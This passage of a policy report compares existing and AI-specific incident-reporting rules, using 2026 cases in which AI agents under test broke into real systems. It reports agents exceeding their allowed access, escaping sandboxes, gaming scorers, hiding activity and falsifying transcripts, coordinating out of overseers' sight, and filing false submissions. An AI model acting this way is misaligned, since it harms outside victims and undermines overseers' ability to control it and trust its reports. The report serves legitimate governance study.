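# Regulating AI failures through existing incident categories or new AI-specific ones

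## What an incident rule does and what the choice is about

An incident rule is a legal duty to tell someone about a particular kind of harmful or dangerous event. Employers report deaths at work to labour inspectors, companies tell customers when thieves have copied their records, and makers of medical devices report malfunctions to health regulators. Legislators wrote most of these rules without AI in mind. These older rules are technology-neutral, meaning that they apply because of the harm, product or market involved, whatever technology caused the event. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have since added AI-specific rules, which apply only when an AI system or model played a part. A government that wants to hear about AI failures can rely on the older duties, write new ones, or use both.

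*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes security tests in which the AI company Anthropic ran its Claude models as agents, systems that take actions over many steps, such as using software and websites. In one test, the agent had to break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the agent that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and a real company had a web domain with the same name as the fictional one. In four runs, the agent struggled to reach the simulated target, found the real company online and broke in. It extracted credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the agent recognised at some point in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it never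 stopped for that reason.

Anthropic found this break-in, and break-ins at two other organisations, only when it searched the records of 141,006 past test runs. It began the search on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents dated from April, and none of the victims had noticed.

The incident raised the question of who had to tell whom. A victim cannot report an incident it has not noticed. Anthropic knew from late July, but the database was not its own, and a third firm, Irregular, supplied the test environment. Anyone whose details were in those rows had an interest in hearing about it, and so perhaps did the police, a regulator, and other laboratories running similar tests. In *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, an explainer for Reuters, Merken and Scarcella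 (2026) reported that a company in the US that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to disclose it publicly unless there is a data breach, an effect on investors, harm to consumers or a trigger specific to its industry. Outsiders therefore depend largely on what companies choose to publish, a limit that Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) acknowledge in *Deviant Machines*, their study of 18 AI incidents from 2026.

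### The parts of an incident rule

The parts of a reporting duty are easier to see in an example that doesn't involve AI. Suppose a warehouse worker in the United States loses a fingertip in a conveyor belt. *Reporting fatalities, hospitalizations, amputations, and losses of an eye*, a federal regulation in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its rules, specifies what the employer must do next.

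| Part of the rule | What it settles | The lost fingertip |
|---|---|---|
| Incident category | The kind of event that activates a duty | Severe work-related injury: a death, an in-patient hospitalisation, an amputation or the loss of an eye |
| Trigger | The fact or finding that makes this event reportable | An incident at work has cost an employee part of a finger |
| Threshold | How severe the event must be | A fingertip counts even with no bone lost; a chipped tooth does not |
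| Duty-holder | Who must report | The employer |
| Deadline | How soon, and from when | 24 hours (8 for a death) after the employer or its agent learns of it |
| Recipient | Who receives the report | The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency |
| Content | What the report must contain | Eight items, among them the place, the time, the names of the injured and a brief description |
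| What follows | What the recipient can do with it | The agency can investigate |

Much of the rule's text deals with borderline cases. A hospital stay for observation alone does not count, and a death counts only if it occurs within 30 days of the incident. An employer who learns only later that work caused an injury has 24 hours from that discovery to report it. The report itself requires little detail. Seven of its eight items cover the place, time, people and type of injury, and only the brief description leaves room to explain how the injury happened.

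The boundaries of an incident rule matter because companies respond to them. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed incident reporting in nine industries and found cases where loose wording let companies avoid their duties. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their breach-notification laws, and companies there did not report thefts in which the intruder also took the encryption key. In states that closed the gap, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Carmakers facing an unclear duty to hand over documents about safety defects denied that the defects existed or that they concerned safety. One later recalled cars for the faults the regulator had identified.

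### Harm-based triggers, near misses and behaviour-based triggers

OSHA's trigger is harm-based, meaning that it requires an injury. If the conveyor had torn off the worker's glove without injuring the hand, the employer would not have had to report it to the agency under this rule. Safety specialists call this a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not.

British law makes some near misses reportable. *The Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences Regulations 2013* list "the collapse, overturning or failure of any load-bearing part of any lifting equipment", so a crane that topples into an empty yard is reportable. A laboratory incident that could have released a dangerous biological agent is reportable even if nothing escaped. Breathing apparatus that malfunctions in a check just before a job is reportable if the same fault during the job would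 have put the wearer at significant risk. According to *Dangerous occurrences*, guidance from HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, these reports let authorities learn what happened and why. Deciding whether to make one takes a reasonable judgement about risk rather than complex analysis, according to the same guidance.

The main argument for collecting near misses is that they far outnumber incidents that cause serious harm. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none, so a regulator that heard only about serious injuries would have missed nearly all the evidence. The drawback is that a threshold set too low buries the recipient in reports of little use. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, suggest that a duty to report before any harm occurs is justified when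 there is little time to intervene, when severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody does, and when no single party can see both the danger and the damage. They model this on the World Health Organization's rule that a country must report even a single case of smallpox.

The counterpart for AI is a behaviour-based trigger, which depends on what the AI did, whether or not harm followed. For example, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use (2026)* recommends that developers' reports on their own use of their models include attempts at unauthorised actions and the acquisition of unexpected resources. It recommends a low threshold so that early warnings are reported before anyone has confirmed misalignment.

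If a rule can be triggered without harm, someone also has to decide whether an event came close enough to count. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions (2026)* contrasts two approaches. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the company supplying the model first assesses whether a near miss materially undermines its case that the model is safe enough. Korean guidance for the financial sector treats a concern that an incident may occur as enough for a report, without that assessment. The Korean approach makes it harder for a company to justify not reporting, but presumably produces more false alarms. Neither is a general system for tracking near misses, and Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found no widely adopted surveillance of AI near misses comparable to what mature high-risk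 industries run.

### What incident rules are for

Incident rules that look alike can serve different purposes. A breach notice warns victims so that they can change passwords or watch their bank accounts, and every US state requires one when certain personal information leaks. Securities rules inform investors, so public companies must disclose cybersecurity incidents only when they are material to shareholders. Product liability law compensates injured people. It imposes no duty to report, and any facts that emerge about a failure do so through lawsuits. The British list of dangerous occurrences exists largely so that regulators and businesses can learn from failures.

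A rule built for one of these purposes can serve another badly. Several hundred exposed rows of data may matter a great deal to a small firm but not at all to investors in the large developer whose agent exposed them. A breach notice can list the leaked records for the firm's customers but omit why an agent in a test attacked a real company, which another laboratory would need to know.

The goals of learning and punishment conflict most directly. Learning requires a frank account of causes from the people who know most, but that account is also good evidence in a lawsuit. A commentary published by the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms, describes "a perverse incentive structure" in which the companies best able to understand AI failures are the most reluctant to document them. Wei and Heim found that few systems serve both learning and accountability in practice.

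American aviation keeps voluntary incident reporting separate from enforcement. Pilots and other staff send reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and the aviation regulator cannot, with some exceptions, use the reports for enforcement. The system has collected more than two million reports since 1975. The same design did poorly on the railways, where only 23 of about 800 companies joined, so the separation alone does not explain aviation's success. OSHA takes a lighter approach, stating in a note in *29 CFR Part 1904* that reporting an injury does not mean that the employer was at fault or broke a rule.

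A reporting duty can work well for accountability even if engineers learn very little from it. Wei and Heim cite a finding that mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general cut consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because it deterred careless practice.

### Misalignment, breakdown, misuse and error

Misalignment means that an AI system competently pursues aims, or uses means, that its developer and user did not intend. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe an example from May 2026 in which an internal OpenAI model had to find earnings data for US counties. It tried disposable email addresses, searched the code-sharing site GitHub for leaked access keys, logged in with one and still failed to get the data. It then gave nine values and claimed to have copied them from a chart on the website.

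The same bad figures could have had a different cause. If the website's server had sent a corrupted file, that would be a breakdown, in which a component stops working as designed. If the user had told the model to get in with a stolen key, that would be misuse, because a person directed the wrongdoing. If the model had opened the right chart and read a 3 as an 8, that would be ordinary error, in which the model does the intended task by the intended means but does it badly.

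Real incidents mix these. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) traces an agent's failures to system factors such as its training, contextual factors such as an unclear task or a malicious web page, and cognitive errors such as misunderstanding a request, and treats them all as links in one causal chain. In the break-ins during Anthropic's tests, the chain ran from a misconfigured network to an agent that kept attacking a real company. In July Anthropic judged the break-ins "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software that runs the model through the test. On 9 September, after a fuller investigation that also covered a fourth incident, Anthropic revised this view and reported two recurring alignment issues. One was biased reasoning, in which the model disregarded or misread evidence that it was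 on the real internet, and the other was recklessness in the narrow pursuit of a task.

The agents' conduct in the original three cases did not change between July and September. Yet under a rule triggered by "misalignment", a company could have concluded in good faith that it had nothing to report, and six weeks later that it did. Lemieux and Abouzeid rate separately how sure anyone can be that an AI agent acted and how sure anyone can be of why. The first rating is high for most entries in their table of incidents, but the second is high for only one, a set of academic experiments on pricing. A rule triggered by conduct can therefore be applied much sooner than one triggered by the explanation for that conduct, though it will also cover events that turn out to be ordinary mistakes.

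### Why misalignment is hard for incident rules

Older incident categories often assume that something broke. HSE explains that "failure" of lifting equipment means that a component breaks down mechanically in normal operation. A crane in perfect working order that set its load down on the wrong site would not qualify. Likewise, an AI agent that finds a weak password and uses it to get into a system has not failed in this mechanical sense.

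The harm may also be slight. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent scanned roughly 9,000 targets, compromised one company's application, and stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Such conduct can do little measurable damage and still be alarming as a sign of what a more capable system might do. Gomez and colleagues met the same difficulty when they scored an exposed database on a platform for AI agents. They rated the harm that had occurred at two to three on a five-point scale, but at four to five if someone had exploited the flaw.

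The developer and the victim may also hold different evidence. *Beyond Predictable Paths (2026)* points out that conventional security reporting assumes a malicious attacker and an injured party who operates the system. When a developer's own agent breaks out of a test, the developer is on the attacking side but never meant to attack anyone. It also has the best evidence, including the activity logs and the model's written reasoning. As Ezell and colleagues note, public incident databases usually lack such material because it is sensitive and submission is voluntary. The developer can see that its model did something dangerous, but often can't see the damage that followed in other people's systems. A harm-based duty on the developer can therefore depend on facts that only the victim holds.

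### Five questions for comparing rules

Rules this different become comparable when the same five questions apply to each.

1. Does the rule apply? For misalignment this often comes down to whether the trigger requires harm, and whether the rule covers internal use, meaning a developer's testing, training or running of a model that it has not released.
2. On whom does the duty fall? The candidates include the developer, the business using the system, the owner of the system that the agent entered, and a testing partner such as Irregular.
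3. When must they report? The event that starts the clock matters as much as its length. OSHA's 24 hours run from the employer's learning of the injury, whereas the four business days under US securities rules depend on the company's own finding that an incident is material. Anthropic notified the three organisations three days after identifying all the break-ins, but months after the earliest of them.
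4. What does the recipient learn? A report may cover only the damage, or also what the agent did and the evidence of why. Ezell and colleagues would have developers keep logs and system documentation for investigators, since a short first report can seldom settle the cause.
5. What happens next? Wei and Heim list four possibilities: the recipient shares the information, publishes it, audits the company or takes regulatory action. Publication can be enough to uncover further cases. Anthropic began searching its old test records because OpenAI had made its own incident public.

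## Four incidents of 2026 that test the rules

The breach that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 is one of the few AI incidents that the victim, the developer and outside researchers have each described in detail. The other three incidents below are documented mostly in press reports and short company statements, and some basic dates remain unclear. In each case, an agent was working on an assigned task and did something nobody had asked for.

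### Hugging Face, July

In July OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. It ran the models as agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, and turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents got around the isolation on 8 July and reached the public internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets that users upload, might hold material relevant to their tasks. Between 10 and 13 July they broke into its production infrastructure, the machines that run the live service. They ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process datasets there, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories.

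Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released that month. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the agents' actions misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. Anthropic did not reach the same judgement about its own break-ins until September.

Hugging Face was the first to find and announce the intrusion. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous AI agent was responsible, but not which model the agent used or whose model it was. It had already informed law enforcement. The dates below come from that disclosure and from OpenAI's technical report.

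| Date (2026) | What OpenAI and Hugging Face knew or did |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of internet access that the rules of the test forbid |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert leads OpenAI's responders to agents using such a board during an ExploitGym test; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal tool, and OpenAI takes it offline |
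| 6–7 July | OpenAI reports a flaw in the tool to its maker, then resumes security tests |
| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion publicly |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | An alert about agents inside OpenAI's own network starts a new investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, connects the two cases and tells Hugging Face |
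| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That is true of the activity on OpenAI's own network, but the alert came three days after Hugging Face went public and six days after the intrusion ended. OpenAI's disclosure was quick measured from 20 July, when it connected its agents to the breach. It looks much slower measured from the first signs that agents were getting around their restrictions, although those signs came before the July intrusion at Hugging Face. OpenAI concedes that some of them could have prompted an earlier response. It also reports that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board in early July.

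The known harm is to data and systems. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's later finding that the agents reached only five datasets belonging to customers, all apparently connected with security exercises. The only customer records they read were operational metadata tied to search queries. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents also copied some private data into public datasets and got into Hugging Face's internal messaging platform, where any personal information would more likely belong to employees.

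OpenAI found that its agents had also used four accounts on four other services, one as a relay and another for storage. Modal, a cloud computing company, at first seemed to be one of the victims. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Modal said the agent had accessed its systems, and that Hugging Face then clarified that the agent had entered an application one of Modal's customers had left unsecured. Modal's own infrastructure was intact. The list of victims took more than two weeks after the attack to settle. OpenAI was also a victim of its own agents. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

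Anthropic's Claude models also broke into real organisations during tests, as described earlier, and Axios reports that Meta has said its models hacked real systems before release.

### What METR could and could not examine

OpenAI let outsiders study the agents' behaviour. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

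The team worked from a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. About 1,200 agents used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received impossible exercises, which neither OpenAI nor the designers of ExploitGym had intended, and were looking for a general way to trick the automatic scorer into passing them. They joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

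Hugging Face had concluded that the agents came to steal the test answers. METR thinks this is probably wrong. According to METR, the agents had already worked out how to generate the answers, but they mistakenly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, so they looked for clues about how it worked. The two accounts agree on what the agents did to Hugging Face but not on why, even though METR could read the agents' written reasoning. A regulator reading a first report a few days after an incident would have far less evidence.

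The agents also researched how to falsify their own transcripts, which any later investigation would depend on. METR found small, successful falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, apparently made as experiments. It saw no sign that agents had managed to hide anything larger, but could not rule it out.

METR's access had limits. OpenAI set the period to be covered, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour. The following were out of scope:

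- how far the security compromise extended;
- how the behaviour had arisen in training, and how to correct it;
- whether OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned fixes were adequate;
- the incidents in May, and the later attack on OpenAI's own network.

OpenAI had locked away the research model after the incident, so the team could not run it. The team could request data from OpenAI's systems but not retrieve any itself. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, and it removed some context about how the model was trained and used. METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text noted otherwise.

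The three-person team could not read all of these transcripts. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so the team delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The agents made mistakes that the team took some time to notice, and METR could not rule out that the agents had lied.

METR also disclosed that it knew its report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some drafting decisions. It stands by its conclusions, but any voluntary investigation is likely to face the same conflict.

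METR's work is therefore good evidence of what the agents did and reasonable evidence of why they did it. METR did not test OpenAI's account of what its staff knew and when. It did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, and checking the report's claims was outside the agreed scope. OpenAI is the only source for most of the dates in the table above.

### A German wiki, May to September

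DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit, was dormant until AI agents turned it into a message board. They shared ways to cheat on tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide their behaviour. The software developer Simon Willison dates the first posts there to 24 May, after test edits on another wiki on 11 May, in his summary of the researchers' report that exposed the episode.

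The site's moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and took them for spam. According to Business Today (2026), the agents had made thousands of edits within a week by 16 June, and the moderator spent tens of hours deleting pages one by one, working part of every evening for six weeks. When the agents detected that pages were disappearing in alphabetical order, they made backups with names beginning "ZZZ".

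In late August Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd were searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agent activity. They found more than 15,000 edits by agents on DseWiki. Seetharaman and Satter broke the story for Reuters in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* on 4 September, the day the researchers published their findings.

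The evidence linking the agents to OpenAI was at first circumstantial. About half of them used names that suggested a connection, server logs linked them to a Microsoft cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees had repeatedly visited the site after the episode. OpenAI accepted the connection in a 5 September statement, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. OpenAI said it had regarded the wiki as a case of misalignment like others it had already described publicly. It added that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, including cases that "don't look like traditional security incidents", and it promised a framework.

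That answer matters for incident rules because how OpenAI classified the event shaped what it disclosed. The company treated the Hugging Face breach as a security incident and published an account the day after making the connection, but it treated the wiki as misalignment, and the public learned of it from other people. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and so would not have belonged in the report on that incident.

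The main dispute is over when OpenAI learned of the wiki. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that officials knew weeks before the story appeared and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face breach. The researchers suggest that OpenAI knew by June and took steps to cut off the agents' access, according to a letter of 9 September from the Office of US Senator Blumenthal (2026). If so, someone at the company knew where the posts were coming from while the moderator was still deleting them as spam. A filing with European regulators might settle the date, but Fortune (2026) reported that the European Commission confirmed only that it had received one, not when.

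Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, said the agents' efforts to tamper with the website amounted to attempted hacking, a description OpenAI rejected. Four people told Reuters that some investigators at OpenAI had wanted to look more widely at this kind of activity and met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident.

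DseWiki was probably not the only such site. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that by 10 September volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Most of the finds were small, and much of the activity lacked independent confirmation. The volunteers could read what the agents had posted, but for most of the newly found sites they could not tell which company had been running the agents, so the owners of those sites would not know whom to ask.

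### Australia's Medicare statistics portal, June to September

Anyone can download aggregate figures from the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In June, an OpenAI model researching the cost of public healthcare reached parts of the portal that the government says were not public. The government revealed this on 24 September. Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent had accessed both public and non-public files.

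OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its model accessed a Medicare portal, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese raised the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the late disclosure. Hollingworth also reported that the breach might have affected three other government systems. Emails and texts later revealed delays and worries in Canberra, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

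The two sides differ on what the agent did inside. OpenAI says the agent accessed aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files. Albanese said it also wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI did not corroborate this in its published account, and investigators were still examining it in late September. Reading an unlisted file on a public statistics site could be a fairly minor overreach, but writing to a government server alters someone else's system, and investigators then have to establish what changed. Both sides say there is no evidence that the agent accessed anyone's personal Medicare or patient records.

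The 84 days run from the access, not from when OpenAI discovered it, so they are not comparable with the one day OpenAI took to give notice in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI may have discovered the access in September while reviewing old records and reported it promptly, or it may have known in June and kept a government uninformed for most of three months. The government relied on OpenAI's notice, which suggests that the portal's operators had not recognised the intrusion.

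### US visa applications, May to October

Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department through a live government website after practice environments failed to load, Cross (2026) reported in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*. One application dates from May and 19 from August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). All were for non-immigrant visas, and the department had processed none when the problem came to light. Anthropic has since revised its testing process.

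Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that the agents also tried to gain access to a range of government websites and sent a fake homicide tip to Philadelphia police. The tip may be the more serious of the two known false submissions, since police could send officers to investigate it, whereas nobody is likely to act on an incomplete visa form.

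The incidents became public on 9 October, when Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) revealed in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that Anthropic had reported them. The White House's new AI task force responded by demanding that AI companies disclose unauthorised agent behaviour immediately. Cross quotes the task force as calling the requirement "not optional".

It is unclear when Anthropic first noticed the visa applications. The 19 in August came after 23 July, when the company began searching the records of its security tests for break-ins. That search evidently did not stop agents in other kinds of test from reaching live websites. Press accounts differ slightly on how far the agents got. Cross and EconoTimes describe submitted applications, while the *New York Times* passage says only that the agents "filled out" the forms. Officials may have to deal with a false filing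 if an application was submitted, but an abandoned draft may never reach anyone.

### The features that matter in law

Whether a law applies can depend on whose data was exposed, whether anyone was hurt, and whether the developer had put the model on the market.

| | Hugging Face | German wiki | Medicare portal | Visa forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data exposed | Search-related customer metadata; effect on employees unclear | None reported | No evidence of any, according to both sides | None reported |
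| Model released | Mainly an unreleased research model; also GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear; agents were under test |
| Injury or loss | No injury reported; compromised systems, copied code and data | Tens of hours of a moderator's work | No injury reported; possible changes to a server | No injury reported; no application processed |
| Time from discovery to disclosure | Hugging Face: days. OpenAI: one day after connecting its agents to the breach | Weeks, according to Reuters' sources; over two months if OpenAI knew in June | Unclear; 84 days from access to notice | Unclear; August applications became public on 9 October |
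| Who disclosed first | The victim | Outside researchers, with Reuters | OpenAI to the government, which told the public | Anthropic, to the government |

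## Personal-data breach and cyber incident notification

Data-breach laws apply whether a thief, a careless employee or an AI agent caused the breach. The EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, covers organisations established in the EU and foreign ones that offer services to people there. The duty to report depends on what happened to people's data, so it is a poor fit for most of the four incidents, in which the agents' conduct was alarming but involved little or no personal data.

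### How the GDPR duty works

Article 4(12) of the GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the destruction, loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. The cause can be an accident or a crime. Personal data is any information about an identifiable person, so an agent that takes over a server holding only source code has breached security but has not caused a personal data breach. A company that trains a model on its customers' messages without a legal basis may be breaking the GDPR, but Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Article 4(12) GDPR)* explains that unlawful use of data without a security incident is not a personal data breach.

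The duty to report falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf. If a hospital buys a transcription assistant from a software firm, the hospital is normally the controller and the firm its processor. The firm must tell the hospital about any breach without undue delay, and the hospital decides whether to tell the authority. An AI developer can be both, typically a controller for people who sign up to its chatbot and a processor for businesses that build on its models.

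Article 33 of the GDPR requires a controller to notify the national data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible. European authorities consider a controller aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. A controller that reports late must explain the delay. Controllers need not report a breach that is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk, but they must still keep their own record of what happened.

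The breach report covers the nature of the breach, the approximate numbers of people and records affected, the likely consequences and the remedy. The controller can send this information in stages. It doesn't have to explain why an AI system acted as it did, although the authority can ask for an explanation.

Under Article 34, the controller must also tell the people concerned if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. It doesn't have to if encryption made the data unreadable or later measures removed the danger. If contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, a public announcement is enough. A company that breaks either article can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

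### What happens to the reports

The law firm DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) estimated an average of 443 breach notifications a day across Europe in the year to 27 January 2026, or roughly 160,000 over the year, up 22% from the year before. The figure is an estimate because some countries publish no statistics and many others supplied data for only part of the year. DLA Piper could not say what caused the increase, but suggested more cyber-attacks, media attention and newer laws with their own reporting duties.

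National trends differ. Ireland's Data Protection Commission received 6,521 valid breach notifications in 2025, 16% fewer than in 2024. In the UK, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, notifications rose 40% in a year, from 12,412 to 17,431, according to the ICO's *Performance overview* for 2025/26.

Few UK breach reports lead to an investigation. Erdos (2025), in *The UK Information Commissioner's Annual Report 2024-25*, found that the share that did fell from 6% to 3% in a year. Stephenson Harwood's *The ICO at a turning point* gives 2% for 2025/26. That year the regulator closed 91% of reports with informal advice and took no further action on the remaining 7%.

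Most breaches are mundane, so a low rate of investigation is not in itself a failure. Half of Ireland's notifications in 2025 concerned correspondence sent to the wrong person, according to Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*. But a report of strange behaviour by an AI agent would arrive among thousands of reports about misaddressed correspondence, and the information it must contain would do little to distinguish it.

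The evidence of over-reporting is fairly good. DLA Piper describes authorities as inundated, and the authorities support a higher threshold. Under-reporting is harder to measure. DLA Piper's *GDPR Fines and Data Breach Survey* (2025) attributed slow growth in notifications, from 335 to 363 a day, to companies' growing fear of investigations, fines and compensation claims. The 22% increase that followed does not fit that explanation well. Better evidence may come from Ireland, where the regulator has started checking whether organisations record the breaches they decide not to report.

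### The ChatGPT breach of March 2023

An Italian case shows how the GDPR duty applies to an AI company. On 20 March 2023, a user told OpenAI that ChatGPT was malfunctioning. For about nine hours, a software error had been sending some responses to the wrong users, so people could see the titles of strangers' chats. The error also exposed some paying subscribers' names, email addresses and partial card details. It affected 1.2% of the subscribers active during that time, including up to 440 people in Italy. OpenAI fixed the error the same day.

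OpenAI notified the Irish authority on 23 March, within the 72-hour deadline, and gave a breakdown of the people affected in each EU country. It told the users the next day. OpenAI was about to open an Irish subsidiary, and says it assumed the Irish authority would share the report with the other countries' authorities. The Italian authority heard about the breach from the press. On 30 March it temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, citing wider concerns that included training data and children's access.

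The notification dispute was about where OpenAI should have sent its report. A company with a base in the EU deals mainly with the authority in that country, an arrangement known as the one-stop shop. OpenAI had no EU base in March 2023, so the Italian authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, concluded in its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) that OpenAI should have notified every national authority whose residents were affected. It fined the company €15 million, of which €320,000 was for the missing notification. The rest concerned matters such as training data, privacy notices, age checks and a public information campaign that the authority had ordered. The authority rated the notification failure as minor, partly because OpenAI had at least reported to somebody.

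On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision without considering whether OpenAI had broken the rules. The Irish authority had formally recognised OpenAI's subsidiary as the company's EU base on 15 February 2024, nearly nine months before the Italian fine. The Italian authority argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date, but the court held that any case still open when OpenAI acquired its EU base had to move to Ireland. In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up the substance of the case.

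The reporting duty worked quickly, with a regulator informed within three days and the users within four. But the dispute over which regulator should have been notified was still unresolved on its merits more than three years later. A foreign developer with no EU base faces the same problem today, since a single error could require it to notify the authority in every member state where it has affected users.

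### The Digital Omnibus proposal

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed a law, the Digital Omnibus, that would simplify several sets of digital rules. It would make three changes to breach reporting:

- A controller would notify the authority only if the breach was likely to put people at high risk, the test that already applies to notifying individuals.
- The deadline would lengthen from 72 to 96 hours.
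- Companies would file through a single entry point run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which would pass each report to the right authorities.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, would draw up a common form and a list of high-risk situations. In its *Digital Omnibus* statement, the EDPB supports the higher threshold and the longer deadline, saying they would reduce paperwork without weakening protection. Processors would still have to tell controllers about every breach.

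The higher threshold would probably have exempted OpenAI from notifying any authority about the ChatGPT breach. OpenAI judged the risk to users to be low, and the Italian authority accepted that the exposed data was of an ordinary kind. An exemption may be sensible for a breach that exposed 440 people's partial card details, but authorities would also hear less about small failures in AI products, which can be early signs of larger ones.

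The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* records that the file went jointly to the industry and civil liberties committees, and that an EU advisory body gave its opinion on 18 March 2026. The proposal was still in the legislative process then. Even if it is adopted, the 72-hour rule would continue to apply until the entry point is running, because the GDPR changes would take effect only then. The law firm Taylor Wessing puts that at 18 to 24 months after the law enters into force. If the law entered into force in January 2027, breach reporting would therefore not change until at least mid-2028.

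Reports under the EU AI Act would not go through the entry point. Taylor Wessing lists the laws the proposal covers: the GDPR, the cyber rules described below, and laws on financial services, critical infrastructure and electronic identification. The Commission also plans to add sectors such as electricity and aviation. The AI Act is not on the list, and a separate omnibus law has amended it. A company whose AI system caused both a serious incident and a high-risk data leak would still file two reports through two channels. The law firm Alston & Bird points out that even for the laws it covers, the entry point would change how companies report rather than what they must report.

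### Cyber incident rules

Cyber incident rules can apply even when no personal data is involved, so they look more promising for AI agents that break into systems. They differ mainly in who must report.

| Rule | Who reports | What activates the duty | First deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
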